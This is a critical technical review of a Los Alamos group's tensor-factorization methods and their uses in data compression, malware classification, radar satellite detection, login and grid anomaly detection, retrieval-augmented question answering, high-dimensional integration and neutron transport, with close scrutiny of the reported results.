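In *Distributed Non-Negative Tensor Train Decomposition*, Bhattarai, Vangara and colleagues (2020) used NMF instead of the SVD to compute the cores. Their program turns the tensor into a matrix by separating the first index from the others, and uses the SVD only to choose the rank. It then factorizes the matrix into W and H, keeps W as the first core, reshapes H to bring the next index to the front, and repeats. An analyst can read the resulting cores as features that add together without cancelling or, if the data are probabilities, as parts of a statistical model.

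Requiring non-negativity reduces accuracy, especially at low compression. The team tested ordinary and non-negative tensor trains on a high-speed video of a pistol shot. At ranks so high that the trains saved almost no space, the ordinary train had an error of 0.04 percent and the non-negative one 1.5 percent. At the strongest compression, about 15,000 to 1, both lost more than half of the signal. The constraint slightly improved the reconstruction of noisy photographs of faces. On a scale where 1 means identical to the clean image, the best reconstruction scored 0.88 with non-negative cores and 0.85 without.

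In the largest test, the program compressed a 500-gigabyte tensor by a factor of more than 160,000, with an error of three parts in a million. The team had made this tensor by multiplying random cores of ranks 20, 30 and 40, which together hold fewer than a million numbers, so it was highly compressible by construction. The test shows that the program can recover a small tensor train from a very large array, but it doesn't measure how well real data compress.

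Simulations are an obvious use for compression because they produce far more numbers than anyone will look at. The group's best-known example is a three-dimensional simulation of an asteroid hitting deep water. According to a caption in Hall (2022), *R&D 100 winner of the day*, Boian Alexandrov's team extracted latent features from the simulation. *SmartTensors AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory web page about the group's software, lists asteroid impacts under data compression. Neither source gives a compression ratio or an error, so the example only illustrates the idea. The mixing study provides better evidence. In that study, NTFk reduced about 200 gigabytes of simulations to about 70 megabytes, a factor of nearly 3,000.

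### Dividing the work among processors

The stability test takes much more computation than a single factorization, because the program has to factorize many altered copies of the data for every candidate k. For large data, the group therefore wrote programs that divide the work among many processors. How well this works depends mostly on how much the processors have to communicate.

The programs improve the factors with a simple rule. For H it is

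H ← H · (WᵀX) / (WᵀWH),

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, and the dot and the division apply entry by entry. WᵀX measures how well each feature matches the data, and WᵀWH measures how well it matches the current approximation. Where the first is larger, the ratio exceeds 1 and the entry of H grows. Since the rule only multiplies by non-negative numbers, H can never become negative. W has a matching rule.

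Suppose 100 processors share a table X with many more rows than columns. Each holds a hundredth of the rows of X, the same rows of W, and a full copy of H. A processor can update its part of W without communicating with the others, because each row of W depends only on H and the same row of X. H depends on all the rows, but WᵀX and WᵀW are sums over rows, so each processor computes its part of each sum and the processors add the parts together over the network. The arrays they exchange have k rows and at most as many columns as X, so their size does not depend on the number of rows in X. For a wide table, the program divides the columns instead.

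This scheme is the basis of pyDNMFk, the group's distributed version of NMFk. A second program, pyDNTNK, builds non-negative tensor trains and hierarchical Tucker networks, in which the links between the small arrays form a tree. It runs on top of pyDNMFk because building such a network consists of a series of matrix factorizations.

A third program, pyDRESCALk, analyzes relations within a single set of people, countries or other entities. Its data consist of one square table per relation or moment. Bhattarai, Kharat and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed non-negative RESCAL with Automatic Model Selection for Exascale Data*, approximate each table Xₜ by

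Xₜ ≈ A Rₜ Aᵀ.

Each column of A represents a community, and its entries measure how strongly each entity belongs to it. The small table Rₜ describes the relations between communities. From monthly trade among 23 countries over 420 months, the program extracted five communities: the United States; the United States with Canada and Mexico; China; Europe; and the rest of Asia and the Pacific. Bhattarai and his coauthors call five the correct number. The groups are plausible, but trade data have no known true number of communities to compare it with.

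Because the rows and columns of each table stand for the same entities, pyDRESCALk arranges the processors in a square. With 100 processors, each holds one block of a 10 by 10 grid and communicates mainly with those in its own row or column. In the largest test of accuracy, 4,096 processor cores took about three hours to analyze a synthetic tensor of 11.5 terabytes, or about three trillion numbers. The program tried every k from 2 to 11 and correctly chose 10.

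The team also factorized a synthetic tensor that would fill 9.5 exabytes (9.5 million terabytes) if a computer stored every entry. Nearly all the entries were zero, and programs for such sparse data store only the nonzero ones. Bhattarai and colleagues write in their abstract that pyDRESCALk also determined the number of communities in this tensor, but the results they give for it are running times for 100 iterations. The processors spent more than 90 percent of that time communicating, because the factors of a sparse tensor are dense and take no less time to exchange than those of a dense tensor.

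Some relational data consist only of yes-or-no values. Boolean factorization also restricts the factors to 0 and 1, and it replaces addition with "or", so that 1 + 1 = 1. For example, if two of an employee's roles both give access to a room, the employee simply has access. In *Quantum Annealing Algorithms for Boolean Tensor Networks*, Pelofske, Hahn and colleagues (2021) broke Boolean versions of the Tucker format and the tensor train down into matrix factorizations, and rewrote these as problems of minimizing a quadratic function of 0-or-1 variables. D-Wave's quantum annealers are designed for such problems. They settle toward a low-energy state, which corresponds to a good solution but not necessarily the best one. On a D-Wave 2000Q, the team factorized tensors with up to millions of entries, far fewer than the three trillion in the pyDRESCALk test. A related paper, *Boolean Hierarchical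 Tucker Networks on Quantum Annealers* (2021), extends the approach to synthetic tensors with up to eight indices.

### Data too large for the memory

Graphics processors (GPUs) multiply matrices much faster than ordinary processors, but they have little memory of their own. In *Distributed Out-of-Memory NMF on CPU/GPU Architectures*, Boureima, Bhattarai and colleagues (2022) estimate that a straightforward factorization needs about four times as much memory as the data alone, because it must also hold the factors, several intermediate results and an altered copy of the data for the stability test.

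A sparse table with a million rows and a million columns, where one entry in a thousand is nonzero, takes up about 12 gigabytes. But to measure the error, a program has to compare the table with the product WH, which has few zeros and would fill about 4 terabytes. The new code therefore computes WH in small tiles, adding each tile's error to a running total and then discarding the tile. This works as long as the data and the factors fit in GPU memory.

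If X and W do not fit in the GPU's memory, the code keeps them in the computer's main memory and sends them to the GPU in batches of rows. For each batch, the GPU updates the matching rows of W and adds their contribution to WᵀX and WᵀW. After the last batch, it has what it needs to update H, so each batch is sent only once per iteration. Splitting X by columns would require sending each batch twice. The code also handles several batches at once, transferring one while the GPU computes with another.

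Boureima and his coauthors tested this on an 8-gigabyte matrix divided into 32 batches. With one batch at a time, the GPU never used more than about 0.27 gigabytes of memory, compared with an estimated 24 gigabytes for the ordinary method. Handling several batches at once was faster but took more memory, and with 16 at once the code slowed down again because the batches competed for the processor. H, the smaller factor, still has to fit on the GPU.

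### The run on Summit

The group's largest calculations ran on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Boureima and his coauthors used 4,096 of its nodes, with six GPUs each, and factorized two synthetic matrices:

| | Dense matrix | Sparse matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 2.6 billion | 2.89 trillion |
| Columns | 32,768 | 1.05 million |
| Share of entries that are not zero | all | one in a million |
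| Size with every entry stored | 340 terabytes | 11 exabytes |
| Size as actually stored | 340 terabytes | 34 terabytes |

Los Alamos National Laboratory's press release *Not too big* (2023) calls the run a world record that broke "the exabyte barrier". The 11 exabytes are the space the sparse matrix would take up if the computer stored all its zeros. As stored, it was only a tenth the size of the dense matrix. If zeros are counted, the same number of nonzero entries in a matrix a thousand times larger would amount to 11 zettabytes.

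The sparse run was still a substantial calculation because it had to store and update dense factors. Each column of W has 2.89 trillion entries, so a single feature takes up more than 11 terabytes in single precision. A program that handles small sparse tables well could easily fail at this scale.

On Summit, Boureima and colleagues kept both the data and the factors on the GPUs, which had 394 terabytes of memory in total, and divided only the intermediate results into pieces. The release also presents this run as an example of cycling data in and out of memory, but the evidence for that technique comes from the 8-gigabyte matrix.

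The researchers used the Summit run to measure speed. They enlarged the matrix in proportion to the number of GPUs and checked whether the run time stayed constant. It stayed roughly constant for the sparse matrix, but the dense calculation slowed because communication took up much of the time. To test whether the code chooses the right k, they used a smaller synthetic matrix of about one terabyte with eight known features. The code found all eight in about an hour on a Los Alamos cluster. Neither test used real data, so the exabyte factorization demonstrates computing capacity, and no scientific discovery has come from it.

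### One name and an award

In a March 2021 press release, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2021) presented the group's programs under the name SmartTensors. The laboratory's internal research fund had paid for the work. SmartTensors is a set of separate packages, written in several programming languages, that run on anything from a laptop to a supercomputer. Besides the codes described above, it includes T-ELF and pyCP-APR, which the group has used for text analysis and computer security.

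Boian Alexandrov said in the release that the software extracts features "without any preconceived hypothesis". It does not need labeled examples or a list of possible causes, but its users do assume that the features add up and that none are negative, and they choose a tensor format to suit the data. Vesselinov, the project's other principal investigator, listed the problem of finding the number of features as "resolved" in his slides that year, but members of the group still called it open in 2025.

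R&D World's *SmartTensors AI Platform* lists the software as a 2021 R&D 100 winner in the category for information technology and electrical products, and it also received a bronze medal as a market disruptor. The R&D 100 is a trade magazine's prize for new products, which developers submit themselves. Winning means that the judges considered the software novel and useful, not that anyone repeated the experiments, compared the codes with rival programs on the same data, or confirmed that the features correspond to real causes. The magazine's entry, Hall's notice and the laboratory's web page all use nearly the same sentence, which says that SmartTensors finds patterns "otherwise undetectable" in tens of terabytes of data, but none of them gives an example of a pattern that other methods had missed.

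## Malware, network traffic and scientific text, 2020–2026

Unlike the trade data, computer security has tasks with answers people can check, such as which family a malicious program belongs to or which login was an attack. Factorization is used here as ordinary machine learning, in which a model learns from old examples and makes predictions about new ones.

### Sorting malware into families

Malware writers constantly release altered versions of older programs, and analysts group these variants into families. An analyst who knows a new sample's family knows roughly what it does and how to stop it. *Semi-supervised Classification of Malware Families Under Extreme Class Imbalance* (Eren, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2023) describes HNMFk (hierarchical NMFk), a classifier that identifies malware families by applying NMFk repeatedly.

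Each row of the table X describes one file, using features that can be collected without running it. The columns include how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs, which characters appear in readable text, the size of the file and of its code, and how many functions it imports and exports. Because extreme values can distort NMF, the team clipped outliers to three standard deviations from the mean and scaled every column to lie between 0 and 1.

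NMFk factorizes this table, and each file joins the cluster of the latent feature with the largest weight in its row of W. Some of the files already have family labels. If all the labeled files in a cluster belong to one family, the program gives that family's name to the unlabeled ones. If the labels differ, it runs NMFk again on that cluster's rows alone and continues splitting. The first factorization separates files that differ greatly, and later ones can pick up smaller differences within a group. If a cluster contains no labeled files, the program abstains from naming its members.

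The test used about 388,000 Windows malware samples from EMBER-2018, a public benchmark. Of these, 289,026 kept their labels and the program had to classify the other 99,216. The labels come from an automatic tool and contain errors. The 2,898 families vary widely in size. The largest has 19,260 files in the test portion alone, while most have fewer than ten in total. In the slides *Tensor Decomposition Methods for Cybersecurity*, Eren (2024) calls the number of families a world record. However, 1,982 of them appear only among the labeled files and 168 only among the unlabeled ones, so the program could have correctly named only 748.

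HNMFk reached an F1 score of 0.80, compared with 0.76 for the best of the other methods. For each malware family, the F1 score combines the share of files assigned to the family that belong to it with the share of the family's files that the program found. The family scores are then averaged, weighted by family size. The other methods were XGBoost and LightGBM, which build many small decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, and a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network. Versions marked "self-training" also learn from their own predictions on unlabeled files.

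The comparison is less favorable than it looks, because the score for HNMFk leaves out the files on which it abstained, and the rivals had to name every file. Eren and his coauthors also scored the rivals on only those files that HNMFk had answered:

| Method | F1, all files | F1, files HNMFk answered | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HNMFk | not given | 0.80 | 7.9 days |
| XGBoost with self-training | 0.76 | 0.81 | 4.7 hours |
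| XGBoost | 0.74 | 0.80 | 2.9 hours |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.72 | 0.79 | 30 minutes |
| LightGBM | 0.65 | 0.74 | 3.0 hours |
| LightGBM with self-training | 0.64 | 0.70 | 9.4 hours |

XGBoost did as well as HNMFk on the same files in a small fraction of the time. HNMFk's contribution was to select files that are easier to classify. That can be useful, since a wrong name may mislead an analyst more than no name. But XGBoost could also abstain on predictions with a low probability, and the team did not test this.

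The option to abstain was also meant to help with new malware families. HNMFk abstained on 43 percent of the files from families it had never seen and 22 percent of the files from families it had seen. But only 363 files belonged to new families, so they accounted for about 155 of some 22,000 abstentions, or less than 1 percent.

Choosing k carefully made a modest difference. A version that always split a cluster in two scored 0.77, abstained less often, and finished in under three days. HNMFk is most useful when labels are very scarce. On smaller sets drawn from the ten largest families, it outperformed XGBoost only when at least 94 percent of the files were unlabeled.

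HNMFk also has to factorize old and new files together, so it cannot classify a single file as it arrives. Its successor, MalwareDNA, stores features as an archive of signatures and expresses each new file as a non-negative combination of them, which takes little computation. Eren reports that MalwareDNA classified 84 percent of the files, with an F1 score of about 0.975, and identified nearly all samples of a withheld family as new. The test used harmless software and only four malware families, which made it far easier than classifying the full range of families in EMBER.

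### Satellites among radar echoes

Malware analysts have many labeled samples, but radar operators often have none. In *Detecting Satellites in Radio-Frequency Data via Semi-Supervised Learning* (June 2026), Trotter, Eren and colleagues therefore let experts add the labels after the factorization instead of before it. Boian Alexandrov, by then at the company SLIC.AI in Santa Fe, was a co-author.

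The data are three hours of echoes from ALTAIR, a large radar on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. The team combined them into 2,727 pictures, each covering four seconds and showing the returned power at every distance and speed along the beam. A satellite appears as a bright spot. NMFk sorted the pictures into 25 clusters, and experts decided what each one contained. They labeled several "Starlink" because the spots were at the height where SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites orbit. The team then trained XGBoost on the first 80 percent of the recording to assign new pictures to the clusters, and tested it on the rest.

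Published orbits provided an independent check. In the training period, the Starlink clusters included 44 of the 57 Starlink satellites that should have been visible. In the test period, XGBoost found 9 of 15. Its Starlink labels in that period matched those from NMFk exactly, so the misses come from the clustering rather than from XGBoost. Some detections labeled "Starlink" matched other satellites at a similar distance and speed.

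XGBoost placed 87 percent of the 546 test pictures in the right cluster. However, 476 of the pictures belong to three big clusters, and the F1 score falls to 0.563 when every cluster counts equally. Five small clusters had an F1 score of zero. The 60 percent detection rate is also very uncertain because the test included only 15 satellites.

The paper does not compare NMFk with the standard method, which reports any echo that rises far enough above the noise. Satellites appear as bright spots, so that method might find just as many. Trotter and colleagues plan to test this. They are also running NMFk a second time on the clusters labeled as background, which may contain faint satellites. In early results, the second run has found some that the first missed.

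### Flagging improbable logins

Clustering helps when the interesting events form groups, but a break-in may consist of a few logins among millions, each of which would look normal for a different user or machine. To find such logins, the group uses pyCP-APR, which learns how often each kind of event should occur and flags events that should hardly ever happen.

Eren, Moore and Alexandrov (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Anomalous Entity Detection via Poisson Tensor Factorization*, introduced the approach, using login records from the Los Alamos network to look for the actions of testers who had deliberately attacked the network. The tensor has one index each for the user, the source computer and the destination computer, and sometimes more for the hour, the day and whether the login succeeded. Each entry counts how many times that combination occurred, and nearly all entries are zero.

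The program fits a non-negative canonical decomposition to these counts. With three indices, the expected number of logins by user i from source j to destination l is

λ(i, j, l) = Σ γ(r) a(i, r) b(j, r) c(l, r),

where the sum runs over the components r = 1, …, R. A component is a habit that several users share, and γ(r) measures how common it is. For example, accountants may connect from office computers to the accounting server. If one accountant has never used that server, the model still expects some logins from her, because the rest of her activity resembles her colleagues'. It expects almost none from her to a machine that only physicists use.

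The program then treats the observed count as a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the standard description of independent events that occur at a steady average rate. If λ is 3, the chance of seeing at least one login is 95 percent. If λ is 0.001, the chance is 0.1 percent, so a single login is suspicious. The program calculates this probability, the p-value, for each new event and ranks the events from least to most probable.

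The fitting method, CP-APR, comes from outside Los Alamos. Chi and Kolda (2011) derived it in *On Tensors, Sparsity, and Nonnegative Factorizations* by generalizing the multiplicative rule that NMF programs use. They argue that the Poisson distribution suits sparse counts better than the usual assumption of bell-shaped errors, because a zero then means that an event was very unlikely. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *pyCP_APR* software page, the group contributed the use of p-values to find anomalies and a version for graphics processors.

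*Electrical Grid Anomaly Detection via Tensor Decomposition* (Most, Eren and colleagues, 2023) applied the program to the power grid that serves Los Alamos. A control system there regularly requests measurements from substation devices called remote terminals. An intruder exploring the grid would send such requests too. The team trained the model on real messages from January 2020 and tested it on traffic based on February's, to which a simulator had added about 1,000 false requests among 130,000 messages.

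The simulated intruders knew different amounts about the grid. The score in this table is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if every false request ranks above every real one and about 0.008 if the ranking is random:

| Model | Intruder knows almost nothing | Knows valid values | Also knows each terminal's channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor: terminal, number of measurements, channel | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.973 |
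| The same tensor with time added | 0.982 | 0.719 | 0.798 |
| NMF: terminal, number of measurements | 0.996 | 0.948 | 0.947 |
| Principal component analysis, with time | 0.572 | 0.129 | 0.177 |

Most and colleagues conclude that more dimensions generally improve detection. Adding the channel helped, but adding the time since the last message made the results much worse. Eren reports that adding time reduced the model's uncertainty for logins, probably because people keep regular hours.

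The success of the best model may have little to do with factorization. Its tensor has 24 × 22 × 9 = 4,752 entries, of which only 0.5 percent, or about 25, are nonzero. There are 24 terminals, so almost every terminal has just one normal combination of channel and number of measurements. The team's 47-component model can store each combination separately. Listing the combinations seen in January and flagging anything else would probably have scored about as well, but the team did not try this.

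The team also relied on simulated attacks, set aside for the purpose, to choose 47 components. An operator without examples of attacks would have to choose the number another way. Most and his coauthors acknowledge that an intruder who sent only normal requests at odd times would be a harder test.

### From words to topics

The group's text software analyzes documents much as the group analyzes tumors, with words in place of mutation types. The entries of X use a weighting called TF-IDF, which is large when a word is frequent in a document but rare in the collection. Words that appear in almost every document, such as "result", therefore count for little. The latent features are topics, each a set of words that tend to occur together.

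T-ELF (Tensor Extraction of Latent Features) is the public library that cleans the text and performs the factorization. It searches for the largest number of topics, k, whose silhouette score exceeds a threshold. When a k in the middle of the range passes, T-ELF can save time by skipping all the smaller values. The group calls this search Binary Bleed.

SLIC (Scientific Leadership Identification and Characterization) combines topics with data about authors and citations. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, it can split topics into subtopics, track the growth of a technology in a country or institution, and rank the authors in a field. It also assigns authors roles such as "brain", "working bee" and "mediator" based on their positions in collaboration networks. These positions show who works with whom but are weak evidence of who had the ideas.

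### Topics as an index for a language model

Starting in 2024, the group connected these topics to large language models. A language model on its own may produce made-up facts or references about a specialized field. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program looks up relevant material and gives it to the model along with the question.

Barron, Grantcharov and colleagues built SMART-SLIC, a retrieval-augmented generation system for research on malware and anomaly detection, and described it in *Domain-Specific Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Vector Stores, Knowledge Graphs, and Tensor Factorization* (2024). They started with 30 papers chosen by an expert, followed citations and references two steps outward, and removed papers that seemed off-topic. T-ELF sorted the remaining 8,790 papers into 25 topics in about two hours. Some off-topic papers remained, since one of the topics,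 with 447 papers, is educational technology.

The system stores this material in a knowledge graph and a vector store. The graph has 321,122 nodes and 1.1 million links, which record facts such as a paper's author, year or topic. The vector store represents passages of text as lists of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. The language model searches the vector store to answer questions about what a paper found. For questions about trends or totals, it picks or writes a database query and runs it on the graph. To keep invented facts out of the graph, the team built it without a language model.

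The system was tested on 200 questions, using the same GPT-4 model with and without retrieval. On questions about particular papers, GPT-4 with retrieval answered everything and was right 97 percent of the time. Without retrieval, it declined to answer 40 percent of the questions, and 20 percent of the answers it gave were correct. On questions about topics, GPT-4 was right 92 percent of the time with retrieval. Without it, 28 percent of the answers it gave were correct.

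These questions test access to a database more than understanding. They cover a paper's publisher, its citation count, or the number of papers in the collection that belong to a topic. The graph contains those answers, and GPT-4 alone had no way to look them up. It could not have known the topic totals, because the factorization produced them. To show that topics improve retrieval, Barron and colleagues would have had to compare SMART-SLIC with the same system without topics.

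An expert also asked four open questions, and the system cited suitable papers for all of them. GPT-4 on its own invented a meaning for an acronym. It was also marked wrong when asked for the most advanced anomaly detector on a Los Alamos data set, where the expected answer was the group's own 2020 paper.

Barron's doctoral dissertation, *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2025, posted online in October 2026), extends the design. Repeated factorization now produces a tree of topics and subtopics. A second technique adjusts the numerical representations of documents and questions to fit this tree, so the factorization affects which passages the system finds. In the legal application, the software extracted 10 topics from New Mexico's constitution, 985 from its statutes, 420 from its Court of Appeals decisions and 248 from its Supreme Court decisions.

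Barron reports significant improvements in retrieval precision and fewer invented answers. One legal test gave five systems 25 questions and counted how many each attempted and how many of those answers were correct, so a single question changes the result by at least four percentage points. Another test compared the system with Nemotron-70B-Instruct, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro on whether answers were consistent with their sources. Much stronger models had replaced all four by the time the dissertation appeared online, so their results are a poor guide to how much a current model would gain.

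Factorization can also suggest links missing from a knowledge graph. In their paper on missing links, Barron and colleagues fit W and H only to the known entries of a table and use the product WH to fill in the rest. They repeat this on slightly altered copies of the table, as NMFk does, and make no prediction where the results vary too much. On five networks of interacting proteins, combining their methods with logistic factorization, which predicts the probability of a link, gave better predictions than logistic factorization alone. The dissertation applies link prediction to materials whose status as superconductors was withheld from the program. Known superconductors scored clearly higher than other materials, with the dividing line near 0.5.

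### Neural networks, language models and readable factors

Members of the group ran all of these comparisons. Other researchers could repeat the malware test on the public data, but the grid test depends on private records and an in-house simulator. The only neural network compared in the security and radar papers is the small perceptron in the malware study. Most et al. and Trotter et al. both discuss neural detectors and object to the number of labeled examples that many of them require. This is a good reason to want an alternative, but it doesn't show which method would perform better on the same data.

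In text analysis, factorization and language models mostly do different jobs. SMART-SLIC uses factorization to build an index, an OpenAI model to represent passages, and GPT-4 to write the answers. A current language model could also read 8,790 abstracts and propose its own topics, which would make it the natural alternative to T-ELF today. Neither the 2024 paper nor the dissertation's legal tests compare the two as ways of making the index.

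The group often recommends its methods because people can interpret the factors, and the clearest benefit is that this saves experts time. The radar experts had to interpret 25 clusters instead of more than 2,000 separate pictures. In SMART-SLIC, an expert could read a few papers from the center of a cluster and decide whether to keep the whole cluster. For a suspicious login, an analyst can see which shared habits contribute to the expected count and which user, machine or hour does not fit them.

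None of these studies measured whether analysts worked faster or made fewer mistakes with such information. Eren and his coauthors left inspecting their malware clusters to future work, so nobody has shown that they correspond to anything an analyst would recognize, such as a shared way of infecting files. In the radar system, only the clusters are easy to interpret. XGBoost classifies each new picture by combining many decision trees, so its individual decisions are much harder to explain.

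## High-dimensional integrals and neutron transport, 2022–2026

From about 2022, Boian Alexandrov's group also applied tensor trains to arrays that exist only as a formula or an equation, unlike data such as tumor genomes, login records and scientific papers. The cores of these trains may contain negative numbers, since nobody has to interpret them. The rank only has to be high enough for the accuracy the user wants, and no longer represents a number of real causes. Some test problems have exact answers, so the results are easier to check than most claims about latent features.

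### Integrals over hundreds of variables

Numerical integration is the simplest case. To integrate a function of one variable, a program evaluates it at chosen points, multiplies each value by a weight, and adds up the results. The trapezoidal rule, Simpson's rule and Gauss–Legendre quadrature differ only in their points and weights. Alexandrov, Manzini and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Curse of Dimensionality in Multidimensional Numerical Integration*, extend such rules to many variables. On a grid, the weight of a point is the product of its weights along the separate axes, so each core of the train can absorb the weights w of its own variable:

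S₁ = Σ w(j) G₁(j), S₂ = Σ w(j) G₂(j), …, and ∫ f ≈ S₁ S₂ ⋯ S_d.

For example, the rank-2 train for x₁ + x₂ + x₃ consists of a row, a matrix and a column. Integrating each variable from 0 to 1 replaces it with its average, ½. The row (½, 1) times the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (½, 1) gives (1, 1), and multiplying this by the column (1, ½) gives 3/2, the correct integral. With 100 variables, 20 points per axis and rank 10, the full grid has about 10¹³⁰ points, but the same procedure takes only about 210,000 multiplications and additions.

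The result has two sources of error. One is the integration rule. Halving the grid spacing divides its error by about 4 for the trapezoidal rule and 16 for Simpson's. The other is the replacement of the function with a tensor train. Alexandrov and his coauthors prove that the total error is at most the sum of the two, so an accurate train preserves the accuracy of the one-dimensional rule. However, they build the train by TT-cross interpolation, which does not come with a guaranteed error bound. In their tests, they set the tolerance to 10⁻¹⁶ and typically found ranks between 5 and 10.

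For smooth functions of 10 to 100 variables, the errors fell at the rates theory predicts for each rule. A product of V-shaped functions was harder, because the rules assume a smooth function and each V has a kink. When the kink was in the middle of each axis, one interval per axis gave a poor result, while two or four gave an answer correct to machine precision. When the kink was three quarters of the way along, only four intervals worked. A grid line has to pass through the kink, so the user has to know where it is.

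The most striking test compared tensor-train integration with two variants of Monte Carlo on a function of up to 500 variables. In comparable running times, the tensor-train error was up to ten orders of magnitude smaller. But the function is a product of identical functions of one variable, so its TT rank is 1. Anyone who knows this can solve the 500-variable case by integrating one factor and raising the result to the 500th power. Finding this structure from samples, as the program did, is an achievement, but Monte Carlo neither uses nor needs it. The bell-shaped, exponential and V-shaped test functions are also products, and the others depend on sums of one-variable terms. None of the test functions has variables that interact in a complicated way.

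Dolgov and Savostyanov had already used this approach in 2019, when they computed an integral over more than a thousand variables to more than a hundred digits with cross interpolation. *Tensor-Train Numerical Integration of Multivariate Functions with Singularities* (2021) treats less regular functions and was inspired by a physics problem with ten or more variables. The Los Alamos paper contributes tests and an error analysis for standard integration rules. The group later applied the method to integrals over atomic positions.

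### What the transport equation tracks

An integral is a single number, but the solution of an equation can itself be an enormous array. The Boltzmann neutron transport equation, which engineers use to design reactors and radiation shields, is a good example. Its unknown is the angular flux ψ(r, Ω, E), the rate at which neutrons with energy E and direction of flight Ω pass through a small area at position r. In a steady state, the neutrons leaving each combination of position, direction and energy must balance those arriving:

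Ω·∇ψ + σψ = Sψ + (1/k) Fψ.

The first term describes neutrons streaming in straight lines. The total cross section σ is the probability of a collision per unit of distance, so σψ represents the neutrons that collisions remove from their current direction and energy. On the right, Sψ represents the neutrons that scattering brings in from other directions and energies, and Fψ represents those born in fission. The equation is linear because neutrons are far rarer than atomic nuclei and practically never collide with one another.

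A chain reaction can sustain itself if k is at least 1. When k is exactly 1, the system is critical, meaning fission produces as many neutrons as the system loses. The neutron population grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Engineers also calculate α, the population's growth rate, which is negative when the population is shrinking. They find it by adding a term αψ/v to the left side of the equation, where v is the neutrons' speed, and setting k to 1.

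The time-independent neutron flux depends on six variables, with three for position, two for direction and one for energy. A program replaces the angles with a fixed list of directions and divides the energy range into intervals called groups. In *Tensor Networks for Solving Realistic Time-independent Boltzmann Neutron Transport Equation*, Truong, Ortega and colleagues (2023) used up to 512 points along each spatial axis, 128 directions and 256 groups. The flux then has 512³ × 128 × 256 entries, or about 4.4 trillion. At eight bytes each, they would fill about 35 terabytes, although the paper gives 4.4 terabytes, which would allow only one byte per entry.

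Physicists can avoid the grid by following randomly chosen neutrons from collision to collision. This Monte Carlo method handles objects of any shape, but its error falls slowly as more neutrons are followed, and computing the flux everywhere in a volume requires very many.

### One small matrix per variable

After discretization, every term of the equation becomes a matrix that acts on the 4.4 trillion unknowns and has that many rows and columns. Each matrix follows a simple pattern that a Kronecker product can express. The Kronecker product A ⊗ B of two matrices contains every entry of A multiplied by every entry of B. When it acts on a table, A operates along the first axis and B along the second. If D computes differences between neighboring points and I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, then D ⊗ I computes differences along only the first axis.

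The operator for streaming along x is a product of five such matrices:

| Variable | What the matrix does |
|---|---|
| Energy | leaves the flux unchanged |
| Direction | multiplies by the x component of the direction |
| z | averages neighboring points |
| y | averages neighboring points |
| x | takes the difference between neighboring points and divides by their spacing |

On the largest grid, the five matrices have fewer than 900,000 entries in total, while the matrix they represent has 2 × 10²⁵. Because each factor depends on only one variable, the product has TT rank 1.

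The complete left side also contains streaming along y and z, and removal by collisions. Under the boundary conditions, no neutrons enter from outside, so the flux is zero at the left face for neutrons moving right and at the right face for neutrons moving left. Truong and his coauthors therefore build the four terms separately for each of the eight sign combinations of the three direction components. This gives 32 Kronecker products, so the TT ranks between different variables are at most 32.

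The group then converts every factor to the quantized format, which splits an index with 512 values into nine binary digits. The difference and averaging matrices suit this format because their entries are constant along each diagonal, a pattern with low rank. The group calls the combination a mixed TT/QTT method, in which the tensor train separates the variables and the quantized train compresses the long axes.

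### Solving for one core at a time

To find k, the program starts from a random flux and a guess for k, and repeats three steps:

1. It uses the current flux and k to calculate the neutrons that scattering and fission supply, the right side of the equation.
2. It solves the left side for a new flux that matches this supply.
3. It multiplies k by the number of fission neutrons that the new flux produces, divided by the number that the old flux produced.

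The method stops when the values no longer change appreciably. To find α, it computes k at α = 0 and α = 0.01, uses the two results to estimate the α at which k would be 1, and continues from that estimate.

Step 2 is a system of 4.4 trillion linear equations of the form Ax = b. The alternating minimal energy (AMEn) method, which Sergey Dolgov and Dmitry Savostyanov published in 2014, solves such systems entirely in the tensor-train format. It holds every core of x fixed except one, and adjusts that core to make Ax as close to b as possible. This is a small problem because, at rank 10, a core for one binary digit has only 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 entries. The method then moves to the next core, sweeping back and forth along the train.

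If the ranks stayed fixed, these sweeps could stall at a poor solution because the cores might be too small to represent a better one. AMEn enlarges each core with a few components taken from the remaining error b − Ax, which point toward an improvement, and then discards components that contribute little. The ranks can rise or fall during the calculation, so the user chooses a tolerance instead of a rank.

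### A plutonium slab and a plutonium cube

The first test, from a standard set of problems with known solutions, was an infinitely wide slab of plutonium-239 about 3.7 centimeters thick. The slab is exactly critical, so k should be 1. Truong and colleagues solved the problem with 1,024 points across the slab and between 2 and 32 directions. As the number of directions grew, k approached 1. Its value differed by about 10⁻⁷ from the one the same iteration gave with full matrices. With 32 directions, the tensor-train program was about ten times as fast as the full-matrix methods.

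The larger test used a variant of Jezebel, a nearly spherical plutonium assembly that Los Alamos researchers used in 1954 and 1955 to measure the critical mass of a plutonium alloy. The team replaced the sphere with a cube, whose faces line up with the grid. They compared their tensor-train program with PARTISN, the laboratory's established transport code, which sweeps through the grid cell by cell, following the neutrons in each direction. PARTISN ran on a cluster, while the tensor-train program ran on a desktop with ten cores and 32 gigabytes of memory.

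| Points per axis | PARTISN time (cores) | Tensor-train time (10 cores) | Ratio of times | Ratio of times × cores | Difference in k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1,131 s (72) | 38 s | 30 | 217 | 0.000065 |
| 256 | 5,344 s (144) | 57 s | 94 | 1,348 | 0.000033 |
| 512 | 6,062 s (1,152) | 92 s | 66 | 7,564 | 0.000034 |

The speedup of more than 7,500 in the paper's abstract compares running time multiplied by the number of cores. This is a reasonable measure of the computing resources used, but the running time itself fell by a factor of 66. For α on the finest grid, the corresponding factors were 4,376 and 38.

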